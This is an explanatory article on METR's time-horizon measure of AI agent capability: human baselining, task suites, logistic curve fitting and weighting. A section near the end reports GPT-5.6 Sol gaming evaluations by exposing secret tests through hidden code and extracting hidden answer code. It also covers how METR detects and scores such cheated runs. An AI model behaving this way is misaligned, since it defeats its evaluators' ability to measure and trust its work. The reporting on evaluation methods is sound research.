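# Measuring AI capability by human task length: success curves, the logistic fit and the time horizon

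## What a time horizon says, and why human time is the scale

The time horizon is a measure of what AI agents can do, expressed in human working time. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain that this means, roughly, that GPT-4 working alone has an even chance of succeeding at a software task that takes a person 4 minutes, such as looking up a fact on the web.

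METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. METR's most recent major update came on 20 November 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

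An agent's success curve, *p*(*t*), is its chance of completing a task picked at random from all tasks of a given kind that take a skilled person time *t*. The curve falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon at level *q* is the length *t* at which *p*(*t*) = *q*. The usual headline figure uses *q* = 0.5, while *q* = 0.8 gives a shorter, stricter one.

GPT-4's 4 minutes are the time a person needs for the task, not the time GPT-4 runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People often mistake the horizon for the agent's own working time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprinted New York Times column that is otherwise careful about the measure, introduces it as a way to learn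 how long agents can work before they get stuck. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, suggested a better definition in a January 2026 note for METR (2026), describing the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

A model that succeeds on half of all tasks of a given length may still almost always succeed or almost always fail on many of them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second try therefore changes little for most tasks near the horizon, and a user would benefit much more from knowing which of these groups a task belongs to.

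A time horizon also doesn't measure what share of a job an agent can do. An agent with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the 8 hours is how long a task takes someone closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, both of which much real work lacks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

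### The trouble with test scores

AI research already has hundreds of benchmarks, but their scores are hard to compare. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and its score is usually the percentage that a model gets right, which has no unit. Adding fifty hard questions would lower every score, even though the models hadn't changed. If a model gets 60% on one exam and 30% on another, the whole difference may come from the exams.

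Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once the best models score close to 100%, and Kwa and colleagues note that this happens faster and faster. Some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, start from artificially low model scores because their questions were filtered against the best language models of the day, which biases any comparison with people. No ordinary test can usefully compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, because questions that GPT-2 has a chance of answering are too easy to measure anything in the later model.

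Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. The original suite had 170 tasks, which take from about one second to 30 hours. Answering a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run about thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours. On the same scale, GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

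A time horizon is expressed in human time, but it still depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would slightly change the quantity being estimated. GPT-5's first published horizon was the 2 hours 17 minutes above. By April 2026, after the new suite and a correction to the fit, Lee gave the same model's horizon as 3 hours.

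### Doublings, odds and the S-shaped curve

Thirty hours is 108,000 times as long as one second. On a linear scale one metre long, with 30 hours at the far end, a one-minute task would sit about half a millimetre from zero, and shorter tasks would be too close to zero to tell apart. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same space, so the step from 2 to 4 minutes is as wide as the step from 2 to 4 hours, and the whole range spans about 17 doublings.

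METR's method measures the time horizon in doublings, so each doubling counts as a step of the same size, even though in hours it adds as much as all the progress before it. This amounts to a claim that going from 2 minutes to 4 makes a task harder for an agent by as much as going from 2 hours to 4. That claim could be false, and it can be tested against data.

The success rate also needs a change of scale, because a straight line fitted to a probability would eventually go above 100% or below zero. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit; a success rate of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the lower limit too. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The table shows a hypothetical agent with a time horizon of one hour, whose odds of success halve each time the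 task doubles in length.

| Task length (human time) | Doublings from 1 hour | Odds of success | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | −3 | 8 to 1 | 2.08 | 89% |
| 15 minutes | −2 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 1 to 2 | −0.69 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 1 to 8 | −2.08 | 11% |

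The log-odds fall in a straight line with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of task length. The probabilities follow a flattened S, called the logistic curve. They drop by 17 percentage points on either side of the one-hour mark but by only 9 at the ends of the table, and they never reach 0 or 100%. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. The invented agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

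### Misreadings that the curve explains

The same table shows why nobody should hand over every task shorter than the horizon. The invented agent, with its one-hour horizon, still fails a third of half-hour tasks and a ninth of tasks under eight minutes. Kwa writes in a note for METR that where errors are serious or hard to spot, some work isn't worth automating until the success rate reaches 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because even if an agent needs a person's help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Working out how much an agent speeds up research would take records of how people spend their time with it (prompting, waiting, checking, rewriting), which a horizon doesn't include.

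Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, presses the objection harder. He considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI and argues that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it at all. He is right about the level of performance, but METR's answer concerns the trend. Horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability. This is weaker support than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa himself warns that they are not fully independent. He adds that an agent can even lower its 80% horizon by getting better at long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross 80% at a shorter task length.

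Researchers cannot yet measure the 99% horizon directly. Kwa estimates that doing so would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

People also read too much precision into the figures. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He trusts the rate of growth over several orders of magnitude more than any one agent's number. He sees little point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the last one's.

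### Item response theory, with the difficulty fixed beforehand

Schools faced the problem of incomparable scores long before AI researchers did. If two pupils sit different papers and one gets 14 out of 20 and the other 11, you can't tell from the marks alone who knows more. Item response theory, a body of statistical methods from educational testing, addresses this by giving every pupil an ability and every question a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and a pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. Statisticians choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of right and wrong answers, which makes the pupils comparable as long as the papers share some questions. Nobody has to judge beforehand how hard a question is,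 because the fit assigns a high difficulty to a question that only the strongest pupils answer correctly.

The resulting scale has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the fit is unchanged too. Kwa and colleagues at METR instead set each task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time and use the agents' results only to learn about the agents. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, an agent's ability can then be expressed in minutes and hours.

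Nguyen and Fithian point to a precedent in the teaching of reading, the Lexile Framework. It ties readers' ability to something outside the test, the difficulty of texts, so that a score can guide the choice of a book. By contrast, the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress built on item response theory, has no outside anchor. It can therefore combine many benchmarks for which nobody has timed people, but its points are harder to interpret than hours.

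METR's method gives up the ability to correct a misleading task length. Suppose agents find some ten-minute task harder than most two-hour tasks. Ordinary item response theory would move it up the difficulty scale, whereas METR's fit leaves it at ten minutes. Nguyen and Fithian restored the learned difficulties and compared them with human time on METR's tasks. Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

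### For and against human time

Human time still has several advantages as an external scale. Everyone knows what an hour of work is, and the unit covers tasks from a glance at a file name to a project of several weeks. People can also supply the times before any agent has tried the tasks, so the scale doesn't change when a new model appears.

Task length is also plausibly connected to what agents find hard. METR argued in its launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. If a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing a chain of 13 or 14 steps. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of finishing 69, a chain about five times as long.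 Real agents can recover from mistakes, and getting better at this seems to be part of their progress. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they found that a GPT-4 agent had kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, and an agent running on OpenAI's later o1 in 2 of 32. On their tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in average success.

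The tasks that take people a long time aren't always the ones that take machines a long time. Searching ten million words for one sentence would take a person weeks, but software can split the job into pieces and run them all at once. METR excludes such cases by defining a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially divide, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This removes the easiest counterexamples, but it also means the scale is valid only for work that meets the definition. Tasks that are quick for people but difficult for machines are harder to exclude this way. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because agents see poorly, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

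Even within one field, task length can matter less than the kind of work. OpenAI tracked its coding agents on its own research tasks, and *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a success rate of 46% on tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, a drop of 11 points when the length doubled. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users, a gap of 54 points. In log-odds, that gap equals the effect of a little over five doublings of task length, the difference between a one-hour task and one of nearly forty hours. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of work may also differ in length, but it suggests how far off a forecast from length alone could be.

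Human time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The agents performed as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

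## Timing people and scoring agents

METR calculates an agent's time horizon from how long each task takes a person and which attempts the agent passed or failed. It has to decide whom to time, which attempts to keep and what counts as a pass. Some of these decisions can double an agent's horizon, and one changed a recent result more than twentyfold.

### Three collections of tasks

METR drew the 170 tasks of the original suite from three collections. The shortest come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which has 66 single-step tasks that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password (credentials.txt). Others involve choosing which team should look into an alert, completing a word of code or doing simple arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA because the shortest tasks they already had took about a minute, which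 was too long for early models. GPT-3 failed everything in the other two collections but got 65% of SWAA right. The task writers had not seen any model attempt the SWAA tasks. They started with 71 and dropped five that more than one person had failed.

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). The original suite has 97 HCAST tasks, grouped into 46 families of similar tasks, and they take from one minute to 30 hours. The crossword family, for example, includes making a 3-by-3 puzzle and making a 5-by-5 one. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, while fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes an expert several hours. Each task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. Agents can attempt every task by typing commands, without a mouse.

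RE-Bench supplies the last seven tasks, which are machine-learning research problems, each with a length of 8 hours. In one, the person gets a language model whose internal table of word representations is scrambled and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, the person has to write fast graphics-chip code that computes running totals over a hundred billion numbers.

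SWAA tasks mostly take people 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mostly take more than 4 minutes. This leaves few tasks in between across the three collections, so METR has little data for estimating an agent's horizon if it falls in that range.

In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The revisions changed the task itself in 40 cases and the human time in 26. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could pass by a trick. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Switching to TH1.1 lengthened GPT-5's horizon but shortened that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, and in November it added a third suite, TH2, with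 far longer tasks.

### Whom METR timed

METR calls the people it times "baseliners". For HCAST and RE-Bench, they were outside contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio, partly to catch anyone using AI tools where the rules forbade them. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

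This setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt. That hardly matters for a two-hour task, but it would be longer than a two-second task itself. For SWAA, METR's own staff therefore used a custom web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. They attempted each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three times. Across TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian give a typical number of about four attempts per task.

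METR then combines several people's times into one length by taking their geometric mean. Suppose three people finish a task in 30 minutes, 60 minutes and 4 hours. The ordinary average is 110 minutes, longer than two of the three people took. The geometric mean averages doublings. Sixty minutes is one doubling above 30 minutes and 4 hours is three, so the average is one and a third doublings above 30 minutes, or about 76 minutes. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times on a task are spread roughly symmetrically when measured in doublings, and because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average.

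### Only successes count

The original suite used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People rarely failed at SWAA (13 of 249 attempts), but they often failed at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench together, but their appendix reports the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST. By the first count, 49% of the attempts failed or had some other problem; by the second, about 38% did. METR left these attempts out when it calculated task lengths.

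In an invented example, four people attempt a task that would take them 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours if they all kept going. The geometric mean of those times is 2 hours 50 minutes. But the two slower people give up after 3 hours, so METR keeps only the times of 1 and 2 hours and records a length of 1 hour 25 minutes, half of what it should be. An agent that passes half of all tasks like this one would get a horizon of 1 hour 25 minutes instead of 2 hours 50 minutes.

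Luck can also shorten a task's recorded length. If every attempt takes an hour but only one in four succeeds, METR records a length of one hour, even though someone who kept trying until they succeeded would need four hours on average.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. To use the failures properly, they would need to measure how each task's chance of success rises with the time spent on it, which would take far more attempts than they could pay for. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no machine equivalent. Many baseliners seemed to lack the right expertise, or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and starting another task.

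The second reason is only partly convincing. People who quit because a task is hard would have raised its recorded length if they had finished, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from people who quit out of boredom. Kwa and colleagues accept that the recorded lengths are biased downwards, especially for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

The measured times for short tasks may be too long. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Agents read the instructions almost instantly. If measured times are too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, then older agents' horizons are overestimated and newer agents' horizons are underestimated, which makes progress look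 slower than it was.

### How far the baseliners would get

METR also fitted its curve to the baseliners, the professionals whose completion times set the scale, this time counting their failures. By this method, their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. METR paid them for up to 8 hours on a task, so one would naturally have expected a horizon of around 8 hours. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon than the baseliners, at 110 minutes.

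Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because people had an incentive to give up early, and they warn against comparing it with the agents' horizons. The figure still shows how much the success-only rule matters. If METR judged people as it judges agents, most of its baseliners would fail an 8-hour task.

Some forum writers would rather use the human failures than discard them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so requiring a fixed 50% at every length holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. It proposes finding the length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. The idea is appealing in principle, but the crossing point is very unstable, because a small shift in one curve moves it a long way when the two run almost side by side. In a discussion headed *Claude now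 has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a defender of the approach concedes that if people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The same writer points out that the estimated date at which agents reach human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

### Lengths that nobody measured

For some tasks METR has no usable human time, either because nobody made a proper timed attempt or because too few people succeeded. Its staff estimate the length of these tasks from informal test runs or from similar tasks. They estimated 21 tasks in the original suite, about one in eight. Nguyen and Fithian put the share in TH1.1 at 29%, or roughly 66 tasks.

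The estimates are concentrated where they matter most for current agents. Only 5 of TH1.1's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured times, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without timing people on any more of them. If its staff guessed twice the true length for all the long tasks, the horizons of the best agents could be too long by as much as a factor of two, while GPT-4's would barely change. (Having few long tasks also widens the statistical error, even if every length is right.)

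Kwa and colleagues ran a small check on how well experts estimate task lengths. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from open-source software, includes estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix each bug. METR's contractors attempted four bugs estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two bugs estimated at 1 to 4 hours, they took between 2 and 3 hours. The estimators had assumed an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, which explains part of the gap between estimated and actual times on the short bugs. Six bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, and none was long enough to test an estimate of 10 or 20 hours.

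### Contractors and maintainers

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from a small set of real problems in METR's own analysis code, four of which had times for both groups. The maintainers graded each solution as they would any proposed change, giving it 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only minor blemishes, 0.25 if it needed changes before they could accept it, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

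| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The lowest ratio comes from a solution that the maintainers would have sent back, so finishing the job properly would have taken that contractor even longer. (The contractor on Issue 9 also worked on a slightly different version of it.)

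Issue 11 was the easiest for the maintainers, who only had to write simple comments in ten files. It took them five minutes, but it took the contractor an hour and a half. Agents failed it in all 30 runs. That would be surprising for a five-minute task, but it's about what you would expect from the agents of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) on a task that takes an hour and a half.

However, the contractors and the agents had trouble for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out, for example, what the program DVC was. The agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a working codebase. Contractor time may therefore have matched the agents' results partly by coincidence, and there were too few problems to rule that out.

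With these ratios, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work on a familiar codebase. The reduction should be smaller for the tasks in METR's suite, which need much less background knowledge. Even on those tasks, the contractors in the recordings spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up a network connection.

### Running the agents

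METR gives agents the same instructions and tools that the baseliners get. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. In the basic version, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 did poorly with this scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it one in which the model proposes six actions, scores each twice and carries out the one with the best average score.

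Engineers spend more time finding a suitable setup for some models than for others. In the original study, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got two to three weeks of an engineer's time, while the other models used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. Kwa and colleagues consider their results a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. They developed the scaffolds on separate tasks to avoid tailoring the software to the test.

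An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR repeats each task. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives eight runs as typical, while its public page of current horizons describes six. GPT-2 can read only a short stretch of text at a time, so it couldn't use the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues assigned it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, which seems fair because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero.

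Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. METR sets the token limit high enough that most models stop improving long before they reach it, and checks afterwards whether an agent had enough. Kwa and colleagues valued human work at $143.61 an hour and found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would, or under $15 for a one-hour task. Agents might do better if METR spent more on each run, for example by making several attempts and choosing the best, and they could still cost less than a person.

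The scaffold and the software that runs the tests can also affect the result. When METR switched from its own testing system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five agents on the original tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Part of this is chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria. On the TH1.1 tasks, METR compared three agents and found almost no difference, with o3 at 116 minutes in one system and 119 in the other.

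### From scores to passes

METR's fit requires every run to be marked as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are already scored that way, but others give a score between 0 and 1, so METR has to choose a pass mark for them. For HCAST, it uses the target score that contractors had to reach for their times to count.

RE-Bench tasks are never finished, because it's always possible to make a program a little faster or a model a little more accurate. METR therefore fixed the time instead of the quality, giving contractors 8 hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for between 7 and 9 hours. METR assigns every RE-Bench task a length of 8 hours, regardless of difficulty.

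This makes 8 hours mean different things in different parts of the suite. The people who succeeded at an 8-hour HCAST task took about 8 hours. Many people who work on an RE-Bench task for 8 hours will score below the pass mark, because the pass mark is an average. The RE-Bench contractors could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark for agents. Under these rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of its RE-Bench runs, and o3 passed 40%.

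Pass marks discard information about near misses. If an agent scores 0.6 on every run of a task with a pass mark of 0.7, it gets no credit. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon about doubled, to nearly 2 hours. They kept the pass marks because averaging a score of 0.5 is usually easier than getting a human-level result half the time. That is a good reason, since the horizon is supposed to describe completed tasks.

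### What to do about cheating

A scoring program can only check for what its developers anticipated, and agents sometimes pass in ways they didn't intend. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Its staff look for suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and their own reading, and several people review the runs they find. The standard rule is to score a run that involved cheating as a failure.

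That rule became decisive when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The agent cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

There are three ways to treat such runs. The table applies them to an invented example in which an agent attempts a task eight times, passing honestly three times, failing honestly twice and cheating three times. The last column gives METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

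| Treatment of cheated runs | Invented task: passes | Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 8 | 38% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 3 of 5 | 60% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 6 of 8 | 75% | over 270 hours |

Counting the cheated runs as failures makes sense for measuring how often the agent does the job it was given. But this probably underestimates what the agent can do, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting the cheated runs as successes rewards skill at breaking tests, which is a real ability but not the one METR wants to measure.

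Excluding the cheated runs assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone like the honest ones. This is doubtful if agents cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong agent, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark results from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's text, though METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon from a differently worded test.

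### Witkin's objections

Witkin sharply criticizes the data in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer. He argues that the measure is almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human times come from a tiny, unrepresentative group.

METR largely agrees with Witkin about the tasks' defects. His list comes from Kwa and colleagues, who point out that a program scores every task, no task involves working with or against others, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes rarely do lasting damage, and the surroundings don't change while the agent works. Witkin and METR disagree about how much this matters. Witkin thinks METR should have headlined the results on the messier half of the tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. METR answers that agents improved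 at a similar pace on both halves. The messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains some of the low success rate.

He also suspects that agents have seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have read during training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST families in METR's original suite and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 in which the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would raise success on some tasks and not on others, and nobody could tell from the scores which successes came from memory. METR keeps most of its tasks private to limit this. Its best evidence against a large effect is the experiment with its own code, which no model could have seen. Agents did about as well there as contractors' times predicted, which is reassuring, but the experiment used very few problems.

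Witkin's complaint about pay is the opposite of METR's own worry. He argues that paying contractors $50 to $100 an hour gave them a reason to work slowly, which would make the tasks look too long. But anyone who succeeded also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. If a contractor earns $80 an hour and the task's average is 4 hours, finishing first in 3 hours pays $240 in wages and $480 in bonuses, or $720 in total. Succeeding in 6 hours without the speed bonus pays $640. A contractor who hopes to be fastest therefore loses money by working slowly, but one who has no chance of being fastest gains $80 for every extra hour.

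Witkin and METR could therefore both be right, since some people may have taken too long and others may have quit too soon. The baseliners' 1.5-hour horizon suggests that quitting was common, but it doesn't show whether the people who finished took longer than they needed.

The small sample is a stronger objection. Witkin reports that 140 engineers supplied the HCAST times, each doing about four tasks, and that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. He divides the 286 successes by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three completion times per task. Since 21 of those tasks had no usable times, the rest may have had nearly four each, which is still very few. He considers it unscientific to generalise from such a group to software engineers as a whole.

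Kwa and colleagues describe METR's baseliners as probably much more skilled than average, which would make the recorded task lengths shorter than an ordinary engineer's. They also repeated the analysis using only the fastest time for each task, and then only the slowest, and found the results largely unchanged. If the baseliners were all twice as fast as ordinary engineers, every task length and every agent's horizon would be halved, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against any single figure in hours than against the trend. An error would distort the trend only if it changed with task length, as early quitting does, because people gave up most often on the longest tasks.

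## Fitting the logistic curve and reading off the horizon

Once METR has a length for every task and a record of which ones the agent passed, it fits a logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues define the curve by an equation for the log-odds of success. With task length in doublings, the equation is:

ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50% time horizon and *β* is its slope. The part in brackets is the number of doublings from the task's length up to the horizon, which is zero when the two are equal. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by *β*. The invented agent in the earlier table, whose odds halved with every doubling, had a slope of 0.69.

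Near the horizon, one doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about *β*/4. A slope of 0.4, for example, means a drop of about 10 percentage points. METR's formulas use natural logarithms of task length instead of doublings. The curves and horizons are the same, but the slopes are 1.44 times as large.

METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each agent, so testing a new agent doesn't change the horizons of older ones. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit doesn't use release dates either. The growth in horizons over the years therefore comes from the agents' results and isn't built into the equation.

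### Finding the most likely curve

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths. It succeeds 9 times at 4 minutes, 7 at 16 minutes, 5 at 64 minutes and 2 at 256 minutes. Many curves fit these results fairly well, and maximum likelihood is a rule for choosing among them.

For any values of *h* and *β*, the equation gives a chance of success for each attempt. Take that chance for every success and one minus that chance for every failure, then multiply all forty numbers together. The product, called the likelihood, is how probable these results would be if the chosen values were correct. A computer searches for the values that make it as large as possible. (In practice it adds logarithms, because the product of many small numbers is tiny.)

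For this agent, the best-fitting curve has a horizon of 53 minutes and a slope of 0.57. With the same slope but a horizon of two hours, the agent's results would be about a fifth as probable. The best-fitting curve gives success rates of 89%, 73%, 46% and 22% at the four task lengths, and the agent's actual rates were 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%.

The fitted horizon is shorter than 64 minutes, even though the agent succeeded in exactly half of its 64-minute attempts. There were only ten of those attempts, and one more failure would have lowered the rate to 40%. The fit also uses the other thirty attempts, which suggest that the agent was a little lucky at 64 minutes. Assuming a shape for the curve lets METR use tasks of every length to locate the horizon, but it also means that results on very short or very long tasks can shift the horizon even when it is far from those lengths.

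### Weighting runs and task families

The calculation above treats all forty attempts as independent, like separate coin tosses. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's data, but add that this doesn't necessarily make the fitted curves wrong. An agent that passes a task once will often pass it again, so eight runs of one task provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks.

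METR averages the agent's repeated runs on each task, so each task enters the calculation once, as a success rate. A task with eight runs therefore counts no more than a task with six.

Similar tasks cause the same problem on a larger scale. The TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks in only 79 families, and METR reports that each family contains between 1 and 20 tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

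Suppose an agent attempts 20 one-hour tasks, of which 16 are variations on one puzzle and 4 have nothing in common. It passes all the puzzles and fails the other 4 tasks. If every task counts equally, its success rate is 80%. If every family counts equally, its success rate is 20%, because it passed one family out of five. Under METR's rule, each puzzle has a weight of one quarter, so the 16 puzzles together count as much as the 4 unrelated tasks and the success rate is 50%.

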